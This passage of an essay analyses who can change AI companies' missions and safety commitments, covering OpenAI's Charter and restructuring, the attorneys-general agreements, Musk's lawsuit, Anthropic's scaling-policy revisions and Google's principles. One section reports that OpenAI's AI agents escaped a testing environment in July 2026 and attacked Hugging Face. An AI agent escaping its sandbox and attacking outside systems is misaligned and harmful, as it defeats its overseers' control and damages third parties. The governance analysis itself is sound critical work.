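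This is the kind of disclaimer that Scanlon recommended, but OpenAI published it eight years after the Charter. It can limit what people are entitled to expect from the new principles, but it can't add a condition to the old promise. Similarly, the well-owner couldn't add the condition that "supplies may vary" after the villagers had given up digging their own well.

OpenAI didn't withdraw the Charter either. It was still on the company's website in August 2026, although in June OpenAI (2026) had said that "five core principles" guided its work and linked to the new principles. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained which text governs if the two differ, or why it left out the promise about a safer rival. This is hard to reconcile with its assurance that it would be transparent about such changes.

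There is a reasonable case for dropping the promise to stop competing and assist another project, but that case only gives humanity a reason to release OpenAI and doesn't itself release the company. When OpenAI proposed its new corporate structure in May 2025, it explained that the old one had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies. The promise may have stopped serving its purpose for the same reason. If five companies are close together, OpenAI could help one of them and the other four would keep racing.

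In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing if a safer project was winning. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman set out a different commitment in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. It also wants limits on how capable AI can become relative to people, and shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

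The newer commitment may prove more useful because it doesn't depend on OpenAI finding a rival it trusts. But OpenAI also said the limits could change as its confidence in safety techniques grew, and it gave no one outside the company a vote on when that had happened.

### The board dismisses Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used their strongest practical power when they dismissed Altman as chief executive, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Former directors have since testified that he misled them. The 2016 bylaws let the board remove any officer "with or without cause", so if that rule still applied, the directors didn't need to prove anything against him.

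Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. They had no vote on who ran the company, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Within days the board reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

OpenAI had foreseen that money might tempt its staff away from the mission. In 2019 it announced that every employee and investor would sign an agreement that the Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their financial stake. But employees could honor that agreement and still quit together, leaving the directors in charge of a laboratory with almost no researchers.

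It is hard to say whether the directors were right to give in. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have gone on building AI inside an ordinary company, with no charity overseeing it. A director who cared only about humanity might have decided that a damaged OpenAI was better than that. But OpenAI's survival was never its stated purpose. The Charter allows for the mission to succeed through other people's work, so the directors could in principle have let the company collapse if they thought Altman was dangerous enough. Fried and Reiter see the episode as another case of mission guardians damaging their own mission.

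Replacing OpenAI's board did not require amending the mission or the Charter. If the 2016 rules still applied, only the directors could elect new directors, so the old board would have had to approve its own replacement. The procedure may have been valid. But different people now decided what the mission and the Charter required, and Gioino reported that Altman himself had selected the current board.

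OpenAI's later actions suggest that the change of board mattered. In May 2023, while the old board was still in place, Altman told Congress that the company's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission, and he listed control by the nonprofit among its safeguards. In 2024, under the new board, OpenAI proposed to end that control. The old directors might eventually have agreed, since the company did need money. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after civic leaders and the two attorneys general became involved.

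### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, he gave $38 million through an intermediary to help start OpenAI, and he left its board in 2018. His gift was more than a quarter of the $130.5 million OpenAI raised from donors, according to the April 2025 open letter. He went to court because he could no longer vote on a new purpose as a director, and his donations gave him no vote.

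Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by creating the for-profit arm. According to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, he claimed that OpenAI had broken agreements to develop AI for humanity's benefit and to remain a nonprofit. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, valued the suit at $150 billion.

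Musk was an awkward defender of the mission. In early 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI himself, either by owning most of a for-profit subsidiary or by making OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla. By the time of the trial he also owned a rival, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyer Bill Savitt called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. But a promisee doesn't lose his claim because he has selfish reasons for insisting on it. Musk had heard OpenAI's assurances and paid for the work, so he fits Scanlon's description of a promisee much better than most people do.

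On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, decided that Musk had sued too late. Under the statutes of limitations, he could not recover for harm that occurred before August 2021 on his first claim, August 2022 on his second and November 2021 on his third. After deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that any harm he might have suffered came before those dates. The verdict was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted it.

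The court therefore decided when Musk had to sue, not what OpenAI's mission required or whether the company had broken a promise by creating a for-profit arm. The verdict also didn't rest on whether a donor has the right to enforce a charity's purpose, so a donor who sued in time might still face the argument that donors lack that right.

Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Whether he has done so is unconfirmed. International Business Times reported an appeal to that court in the summer, but that appeal was in a separate case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

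The time limit makes it especially hard to enforce a mission that changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and had a new purpose in its certificate by April 2020, before any of the three dates. If a donor had sued then, OpenAI could have pointed to the profit cap, the nonprofit's control and the Charter as evidence that it was keeping its word. A donor who waited until OpenAI proposed to remove those protections might have been too late to challenge the original change.

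Deadlines like this are reasonable because memories fade and companies need to know when old decisions are safe from challenge. By suing late, Musk lost the chance to enforce whatever OpenAI had promised him, but he did not agree to the change. Even if he had won or settled, he could only have given up his own claim.

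## The attorneys general and OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

Before his case came to trial, Musk also tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose by asking California's attorney general to make him a "relator", a private person who may sue in the state's name. The attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a notice the company filed with the federal court that April. The attorneys general of California and Delaware therefore continued to supervise the nonprofit. In October 2025 they attached conditions to OpenAI's new corporate structure, and those conditions now affect who can change its mission.

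### Why state officials supervise a charity

Stockholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company for misusing its money, but a charity has no stockholders, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous or too hard to identify to go to court themselves. States therefore make a public official responsible for holding charities' directors to account. California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts, makes sure that charities follow their founding documents and protects their assets, including those of out-of-state charities that hold property in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

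When a charity plans a big transaction, the attorney general can go to court to stop it or let it go ahead. In a statement of no objection, the office declares that it will not oppose the transaction, usually on conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued one to OpenAI on 28 October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had reached much the same result a day earlier through the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract with the nonprofit.

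Bonta promised not to object to the new structure, which is weaker than approving it. He relied on what OpenAI had told him, and his promise held only if the company had left out no important facts, its business did not change materially and the nonprofit's board approved the deal. He did not certify that the new structure was good for humanity, or that OpenAI had kept its earlier promises. He reserved all his rights, and the memorandum leaves both sides free to take any position in other lawsuits.

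### From the first plan to the agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a new PBC to "run and control" its business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority stockholder. The attorneys general supervise charities, so they too would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business. If the PBC had ignored humanity's interests, only its stockholders could have sued.

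Jennings had opened a review that October, after the first news of the plan. In April 2025 the Not for Private Gain open letter urged both attorneys general to stop the plan, and a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta separately. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later OpenAI told Bonta, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus, although by then it had abandoned the part of the plan that its critics most disliked.

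Public Citizen, an advocacy group, still objected after the reversal. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked the attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business. The group argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal control.

While the attorneys general reviewed the new plan, Jennings hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis to examine it. She and Bonta also told OpenAI's board in a joint letter, which MLex published, that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. They eventually obtained twenty commitments from the company.

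Bonta also had to consider Californians' interests. His statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state alongside its commitments on safety and charitable assets. The memorandum opens with the jobs and money that OpenAI brings to California, and its first term keeps both headquarters there. A state official can reasonably want OpenAI to stay, but that benefits California rather than humanity.

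### Who can change the mission now

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC through Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name. The stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and a power to remove them. While the Foundation holds this stock, the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, listed in the first six rows of this table.

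| Change | The Foundation's part | The California attorney general's part |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the certificate's article on the PBC's mission | Written approval | 21 days' notice of a change to the mission |
| Amend the certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out Class N for harm | Written approval | 21 days' notice if the certificate would materially reduce Class N rights |
| Sell the company or its material assets | Written approval | 21 days' notice if control changes |
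| Create other stock that votes on directors | Written approval, except for some Class B stock | 21 days' notice if the certificate would materially reduce Class N rights |
| Issue more Class N stock | Written approval | None specified |
| Amend the PBC's governance guidelines | Written approval | None specified |
| Give up the Class N stock | The Foundation's board decides | 21 days' notice if this counts as a change of control |
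| Change the safety committee's authority | The Foundation's board decides | Advance notice of material changes |
| End the California memorandum | Written consent | Written consent |

If OpenAI wanted to change its mission from benefiting all of humanity to benefiting its customers, Delaware's default rules would require the PBC's board to propose the new wording and the stockholders to vote on it. The Foundation would also have to approve the change in writing, and to notify the attorney general at least 21 days before approving it. The 21 days start only when the notice contains every material fact. The attorney general could also hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

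But the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto. An attorney general who thought the new mission betrayed the public would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duties, and would have about three weeks to prepare the case before the directors could act.

The Foundation's approval would be a stronger safeguard if the Foundation and the PBC had different directors. In the autumn of 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements. Assuming that a simple majority is enough, those nine could propose a new mission as PBC directors and then approve it as Foundation directors, even if the other two voted against it.

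Legally, directors who serve on both boards would be doing two different jobs. A Foundation director owes duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, and the memorandum requires directors on both boards to take annual training on the difference. This gives an attorney general something to enforce. Still, a person who has just voted for a change as a PBC director will probably seldom vote against it as a Foundation director.

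Not For Private Gain took this objection further, arguing that if the directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power over appointments mostly protects them from big stockholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defence against an unwanted takeover. At that time, OpenAI had not yet agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

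Stockholders can't appoint the PBC's directors, but with a two-thirds vote they can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. It owned 26% of the shares when the deal closed. If every share has one vote, the other stockholders would have needed about 90% of their own votes to remove a director the Foundation supported. If its stake fell to 20%, they would need about 83%. Stockholders are therefore unlikely to take over the board this way, but a director who expects to be removed may become more reluctant to make decisions that cost them money.

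The Foundation could also give up its control. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock, and the six approval rights last only as long as the Foundation holds that stock. Giving it up would presumably count as a change of control, so the board would have to notify the attorney general, but it would not need his consent.

The memorandum is less clear about how firmly it fixes the Foundation's own mission. Under its terms, that mission "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which could be a lasting commitment or just a description of the mission on the day the deal closed. The 21 days' notice covers changes to the PBC's mission, not the Foundation's. But the two missions have to be identical, so if the Foundation changed its own, the PBC would have to change its mission too, and the attorney general would then be entitled to notice.

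### Special rules for safety

On "safety and security issues", the PBC's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission. They may consider profit when they discuss the price of a ChatGPT subscription, but not when they discuss whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid, even if delaying the model would cost billions of dollars.

OpenAI has not published its view of which decisions count as safety issues and which are ordinary business. Not For Private Gain criticized the duty for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying. If the directors considered whether to oppose a new safety law, they might treat this as a safety issue or as government relations, and they could consider the stockholders' interests only if they treated it as government relations.

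The duty appears to be in the same article of the certificate as the mission, so the PBC can't amend it without the Foundation's written approval. But the 21 days' notice applies to changes to the mission, and deleting the duty would leave the mission's wording intact, so the deletion might not require notice. It might still breach the memorandum, in which OpenAI represented that the certificate contains this duty. But an attorney general who learned of the deletion only afterwards would have to try to reverse a change already in effect.

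The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions, could at first only make recommendations to the full board. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members. In September 2024 the nonprofit's board gave it authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models. The attorneys general insisted that it remain a committee of the nonprofit and that its chair not sit on the PBC's board. But the chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all the PBC's board meetings and receives the information that the PBC's directors regularly receive.

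The committee can require safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also calls for a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the board's decision of September 2024, so outsiders don't know exactly what the committee can block.

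The Foundation's board can change the committee's authority. It must give California's attorney general advance notice, but the memorandum doesn't specify how much. The Foundation and the PBC can also amend the contract between them, and need only send him any material amendment promptly. The committee can overrule the business, but its authority depends on a board where nine of the eleven directors also oversee that business.

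### Who can end the agreements

The California memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit both consent in writing. It contains no procedure for amendments, but the two parties could presumably replace it with a new agreement. If they disagree about what it means, a state court in San Francisco decides.

An attorney general can also weaken the memorandum by not enforcing it. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, and a successor who cared less about AI safety, or more about jobs, could leave a breach unpunished or agree to end the memorandum.

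The Delaware summary sets out similar conditions, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but doesn't explain how anyone could amend or end them. Ending California's memorandum wouldn't automatically end Delaware's conditions, so OpenAI would probably need both offices' agreement to be free of both sets of conditions.

The memorandum gives the public almost no say. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It must also publish the Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But members of the public have no right to hear about a proposed change during the 21 days, to comment on it, or to take OpenAI to court for breaking the terms. An attorney general could choose to consult them, including the critics who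 had already shown that they had a lot to say.

### What OpenAI gave up and what it kept

The nonprofit lost its power to make the business's decisions itself, and the mission now clearly comes before profit only on safety and security.

Under the new structure, investors' profits are no longer capped. OpenAI had limited the returns of first-round investors in its for-profit arm to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million and earned $1.5 billion, for example, would have kept $1 billion, and the nonprofit would have received the other $500 million.

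In exchange, the Foundation received a 26% stake in the business, worth about $130 billion, up from the roughly 2% it reportedly held in 2023. It also has a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the value of the PBC's shares rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. By December 2026 it had become the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

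The Foundation can do more good with this money than the old nonprofit could with its small stake. But the profit cap was insurance against a future in which AGI made a few investors extremely rich. The mission is about AGI, so that future matters more than its probability alone would suggest. It is hard to tell whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would provide or what the profit caps were when it removed them. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to favour speed when the public might need caution.

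The nonprofit also lost its separate right to decide what happens to AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI technology for the nonprofit to govern and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to its technology, so OpenAI could have built AGI and then decided not to sell it. The Foundation can still halt an unsafe release through its committee.

Taylor defended the result as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", and said that the changes OpenAI made after talking to the attorneys general left both the company and the public better off. A comparison with Anthropic partly supports him. OpenAI's directors must disregard investors' interests when safety is at stake, and the two attorneys general can take the nonprofit to court. Anthropic's trustees may balance humanity's interests against investors' on every question, and outsiders can't enforce the Trust agreement.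 However, the nonprofit's board and the company board it elects are mostly the same people at OpenAI, while Anthropic's trustees are separate from the directors they elect.

### The first year under the agreements

On the day the attorneys general announced the agreements, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), he said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

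In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay in releasing a model. He said it had also caused delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. This shows that the committee does more than automatically approve releases. But he didn't describe it refusing a release outright, and without knowing which models it delayed, or for how long, outsiders can't tell whether the delays were ever a serious burden on the company.

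The committee then faced a much harder test in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a review of OpenAI's compliance by lawyers from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that had found xAI's filings. According to the review, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

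The reviewers argued that the attack was foreseeable, and rated the PBC "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. The rating seems to describe the uncertainty fairly, but the attack alone doesn't prove a breach. The duty applies to directors, and employees seem to have made the decisions in June and July. To show a breach, an attorney general would need to know what the directors and the safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the warnings before the attack.

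The reviewers assessed twenty commitments. They judged OpenAI compliant with five, including keeping its headquarters in California and leaving the mission unchanged. They only presumed compliance with another eight, such as the regular meetings with the attorneys general, because little information about them is public. They rated three "potentially noncompliant" and one partially met, and could not yet judge the other three.

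Another potential failure concerned the independence of the PBC's board. A majority of its directors must have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the board decides which directors meet that standard. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board easily has an independent majority if only employment disqualifies a director. The reviewers also counted a director as conflicted if the director's own business deals with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

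The Foundation may also lack the people it needs to supervise a company of this size. The PBC must provide it with reasonable staff and resources without charge, but the reviewers found no public evidence of staff employed to help the safety committee, whose members are part-time directors. The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive either. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization", although the attorneys general had made the nonprofit responsible for much more than grants. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role.

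When the reviewers wrote, OpenAI still had to appoint a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. It did so on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The new director, Paul Christiano, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. He and Kolter can't outvote those nine, but they may have much more influence on the safety committee, which is small and can stop a release.

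OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due by about 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring. By early December there was no sign in the news that the company had published it, though it could have done so unnoticed. The reviewers wanted the report to explain when the safety committee had used its powers, how OpenAI defines "safety and security", and how the company would carry out the Charter's promise about a safer rival. The report is the only regular account of the mission that the memorandum entitles the public to.

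### California sues

On 16 November 2026 Bonta, who had agreed not to object to OpenAI's structure, sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the attack on Hugging Face. He asked a judge to change how the company behaved. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

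The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta could have brought that kind of claim against a company with no charitable mission, so the case may do a lot for public safety without settling what OpenAI's directors owe to humanity.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. He also said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

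But Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such incidents. The memorandum requires senior people from the PBC to be available to meet his office every quarter, and OpenAI to provide timely information about its operations. If his office still can't find out how many attacks there have been, it will struggle to judge a proposed change to the mission within 21 days.

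### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Jesse Fried, the Harvard legal scholar who studied Anthropic's override, has forecast that OpenAI may ask for changes to the attorneys general's terms before it lists.

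OpenAI would have an obvious motive to seek changes to these terms, because investors might pay less for a company whose directors must ignore them on safety and whose releases a nonprofit committee can halt. But OpenAI could list without any changes, as long as the Foundation kept its Class N stock and approved any new shares that vote on directors. Anthropic's listing showed that investors will buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares in a company they can't control.

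Some of OpenAI's critics want to reopen the memorandum for the opposite reason. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle of Economic Security California, part of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, urged Bonta to "revisit his agreement" before a listing, in order to protect the public interest and the charity's assets. Under the memorandum, Bonta needs the nonprofit's agreement to impose stricter terms, and OpenAI needs his to loosen them. A settlement of the November lawsuit would give them a chance to negotiate both at once.

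## Commitments that can be changed without a vote

A mission to benefit humanity doesn't specify when a company should stop training a dangerous model, or whether it should help build weapons. AI companies have mostly addressed those questions in policies that their boards or managers can rewrite without a vote by stockholders or the public. California's memorandum requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before changing its mission, but doesn't appear to require notice when the company rewrites a safety policy.

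### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic was supposed to have matching safeguards before going further. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund quoted the company calling the policy a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

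Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which followed in July, commits the company to delaying AI development in only two situations. One is when Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. A model counts as highly capable if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

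Suppose Anthropic builds a model like that but can't show that the model is safe, and two careless rivals are three months behind. Under the old pledge, Anthropic would have had to stop unless it used an escape clause. Under the new policy it may continue, because it has no secure lead and its rivals are careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company.

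Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety. The strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cited a RAND Corporation report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

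The company gave up a promise about what it would do later, when keeping it might have been much harder. Williams and Freund pointed out that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

### The Trust's part in the change

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board then approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has had a similar rule since 2023. The trustees can advise, but they can block a change only through the directors they have elected. Anthropic did not mention the trustees when it announced version 3.0 of the policy, and what they advised is unconfirmed.

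Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. It announced version 3.0 on that day, so the public had no warning. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it since February 2025, according to his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He also received private feedback on previews of the new policy. For a year, people inside Anthropic debated whether to drop a pledge that was still on its website.

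The new policy does give the trustees one substantial power. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger its rivals already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. In the example above, Anthropic would probably need that argument, so the trustees could refuse to let it proceed on that basis. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers.

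But all these powers come from the policy itself. The board could delete them after consulting the trustees, even if every trustee objected.

### The changes that came first

Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them that year. A public page lists most of the nine, with marked-up copies that make some of the changes easy to find (Anthropic, 2026). Four changes reduced or replaced earlier commitments.

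| In force from | Earlier commitment | Replacement | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe | May lower its safeguards if a rival is passing, or about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones | None in the changelog |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | Reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
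| May 2025 | Exclude only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from a security standard | Exclude all sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users was a bigger danger |
| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |

The October 2024 change matters most for judging Anthropic's later decision to drop its pledge to pause. Sixteen months before that decision, Anthropic widened the pledge's escape clause, which made the pledge depend on its rivals. Yet it wrote in the changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and left the wider clause off its list of the most notable changes. Someone who read only that summary would have thought the pledge was as firm as before.

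The clause was in a footnote, where a careful reader could have found it. Williams and Freund accept that every commitment in the old policy was conditional in principle, but they think Anthropic gave people the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct them.

Anthropic changed the security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied that standard. The reason may have been sound, because a few dishonest employees were probably a smaller danger than thousands of users trying to get around the safeguards. But a company that can amend its own standard can make it easier to meet just as it takes effect.

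### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025, to decide when a model is safe enough to release. The revised version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first determine that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It doesn't need agreement from anyone outside the company.

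The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee might be able to stop a rewrite of the framework, depending on the terms of its unpublished contract with the company.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain found it much weaker than the first.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
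|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a "critical" capability in biology or chemistry, hacking or AI research | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges the threats and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Not assigned to that group |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

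OpenAI didn't repeal the older framework, so it can say that it has kept all its promises and added a legal document. But the law's penalties apply if OpenAI breaks the newer framework. According to Not For Private Gain, leaving practices out of the newer framework cast serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to them.

A less suspicious explanation is that a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has good reason to put only rules it is sure it can keep in the document that the fines apply to. Anthropic has also written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A law that punishes companies for breaking their published promises may therefore encourage them to promise less, or to move their more ambitious promises into documents the law doesn't cover.

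OpenAI's older framework has also become less useful, even though its text has not changed. OpenAI said it would review the framework for possible updates at least once a year, but as of September 2026 had not updated it for 17 months. The text did not mention that OpenAI now consisted of a company and a foundation, or that the Foundation's committee could halt a release.

OpenAI had also planned to add safeguards for models with critical capabilities before it built one, but it classified GPT-6 Astra as critical for hacking without having done so. The company paused some of its training and testing as Astra approached that level, and it took special precautions, including isolated testing environments and stronger encryption. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising measures that the framework was meant to settle in advance.

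On 18 August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. It had not yet published the update when it restarted its largest training run ten days later, and it is unconfirmed whether it has done so since.

Leaving a framework unrevised can be worse than revising it. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, critics could compare the old and new texts and argue about the change. If OpenAI leaves a promise to stop at critical capabilities up on its website but decides case by case what to do, outsiders can't easily tell whether the promise still governs its decisions.

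### Google changes its principles

Google changed its promises without having to consult trustees or a charity. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a US military drone project, it published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google removed the list in February 2025. The new principles commit it to human oversight, careful checks and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A weapons project could satisfy all of these, depending on how Google applied them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, announced the change. They pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The public learned of the new text when Google published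 it.

Someone who thinks democracies need AI to defend themselves could reasonably support this change and see a complete refusal to work on weapons as a mistake. But the old list was valuable because it ruled out certain projects, however good the arguments for them were. Under the new text, Google itself must weigh each project.

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's leaders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it more independence, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google could refuse because it owned DeepMind, and it ended the talks in 2021.

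Separate control might not have kept the 2018 list in place, since Hassabis helped announce its removal. But it would have let DeepMind's governors refuse a change that Google wanted and they opposed. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Foundation do have some formal power to resist the companies they oversee.

### What California requires

SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

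This is a duty of notice. The law doesn't let the attorney general reject a change because the justification is poor, and it gives the public no vote. A developer could replace a strict framework with a lenient one and still meet this duty if it explained why on time, followed the new framework and covered everything the law requires in the new text.

The 30 days also start when the company changes its framework, so readers may learn of a change after the company has acted on it. OpenAI's memorandum, by contrast, provides for 21 days' notice before a change to the mission.

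Giving notice of a change can still make a difference. After Anthropic published version 3.0, readers pointed out that parts of it were unclear. Anthropic revised the wording in April, confirming among other things that it could still pause whenever it thought this was right. Employees can also object or resign, and legislators can see which promises companies no longer think they can keep. But readers who want the old promise back can only try to persuade the company.

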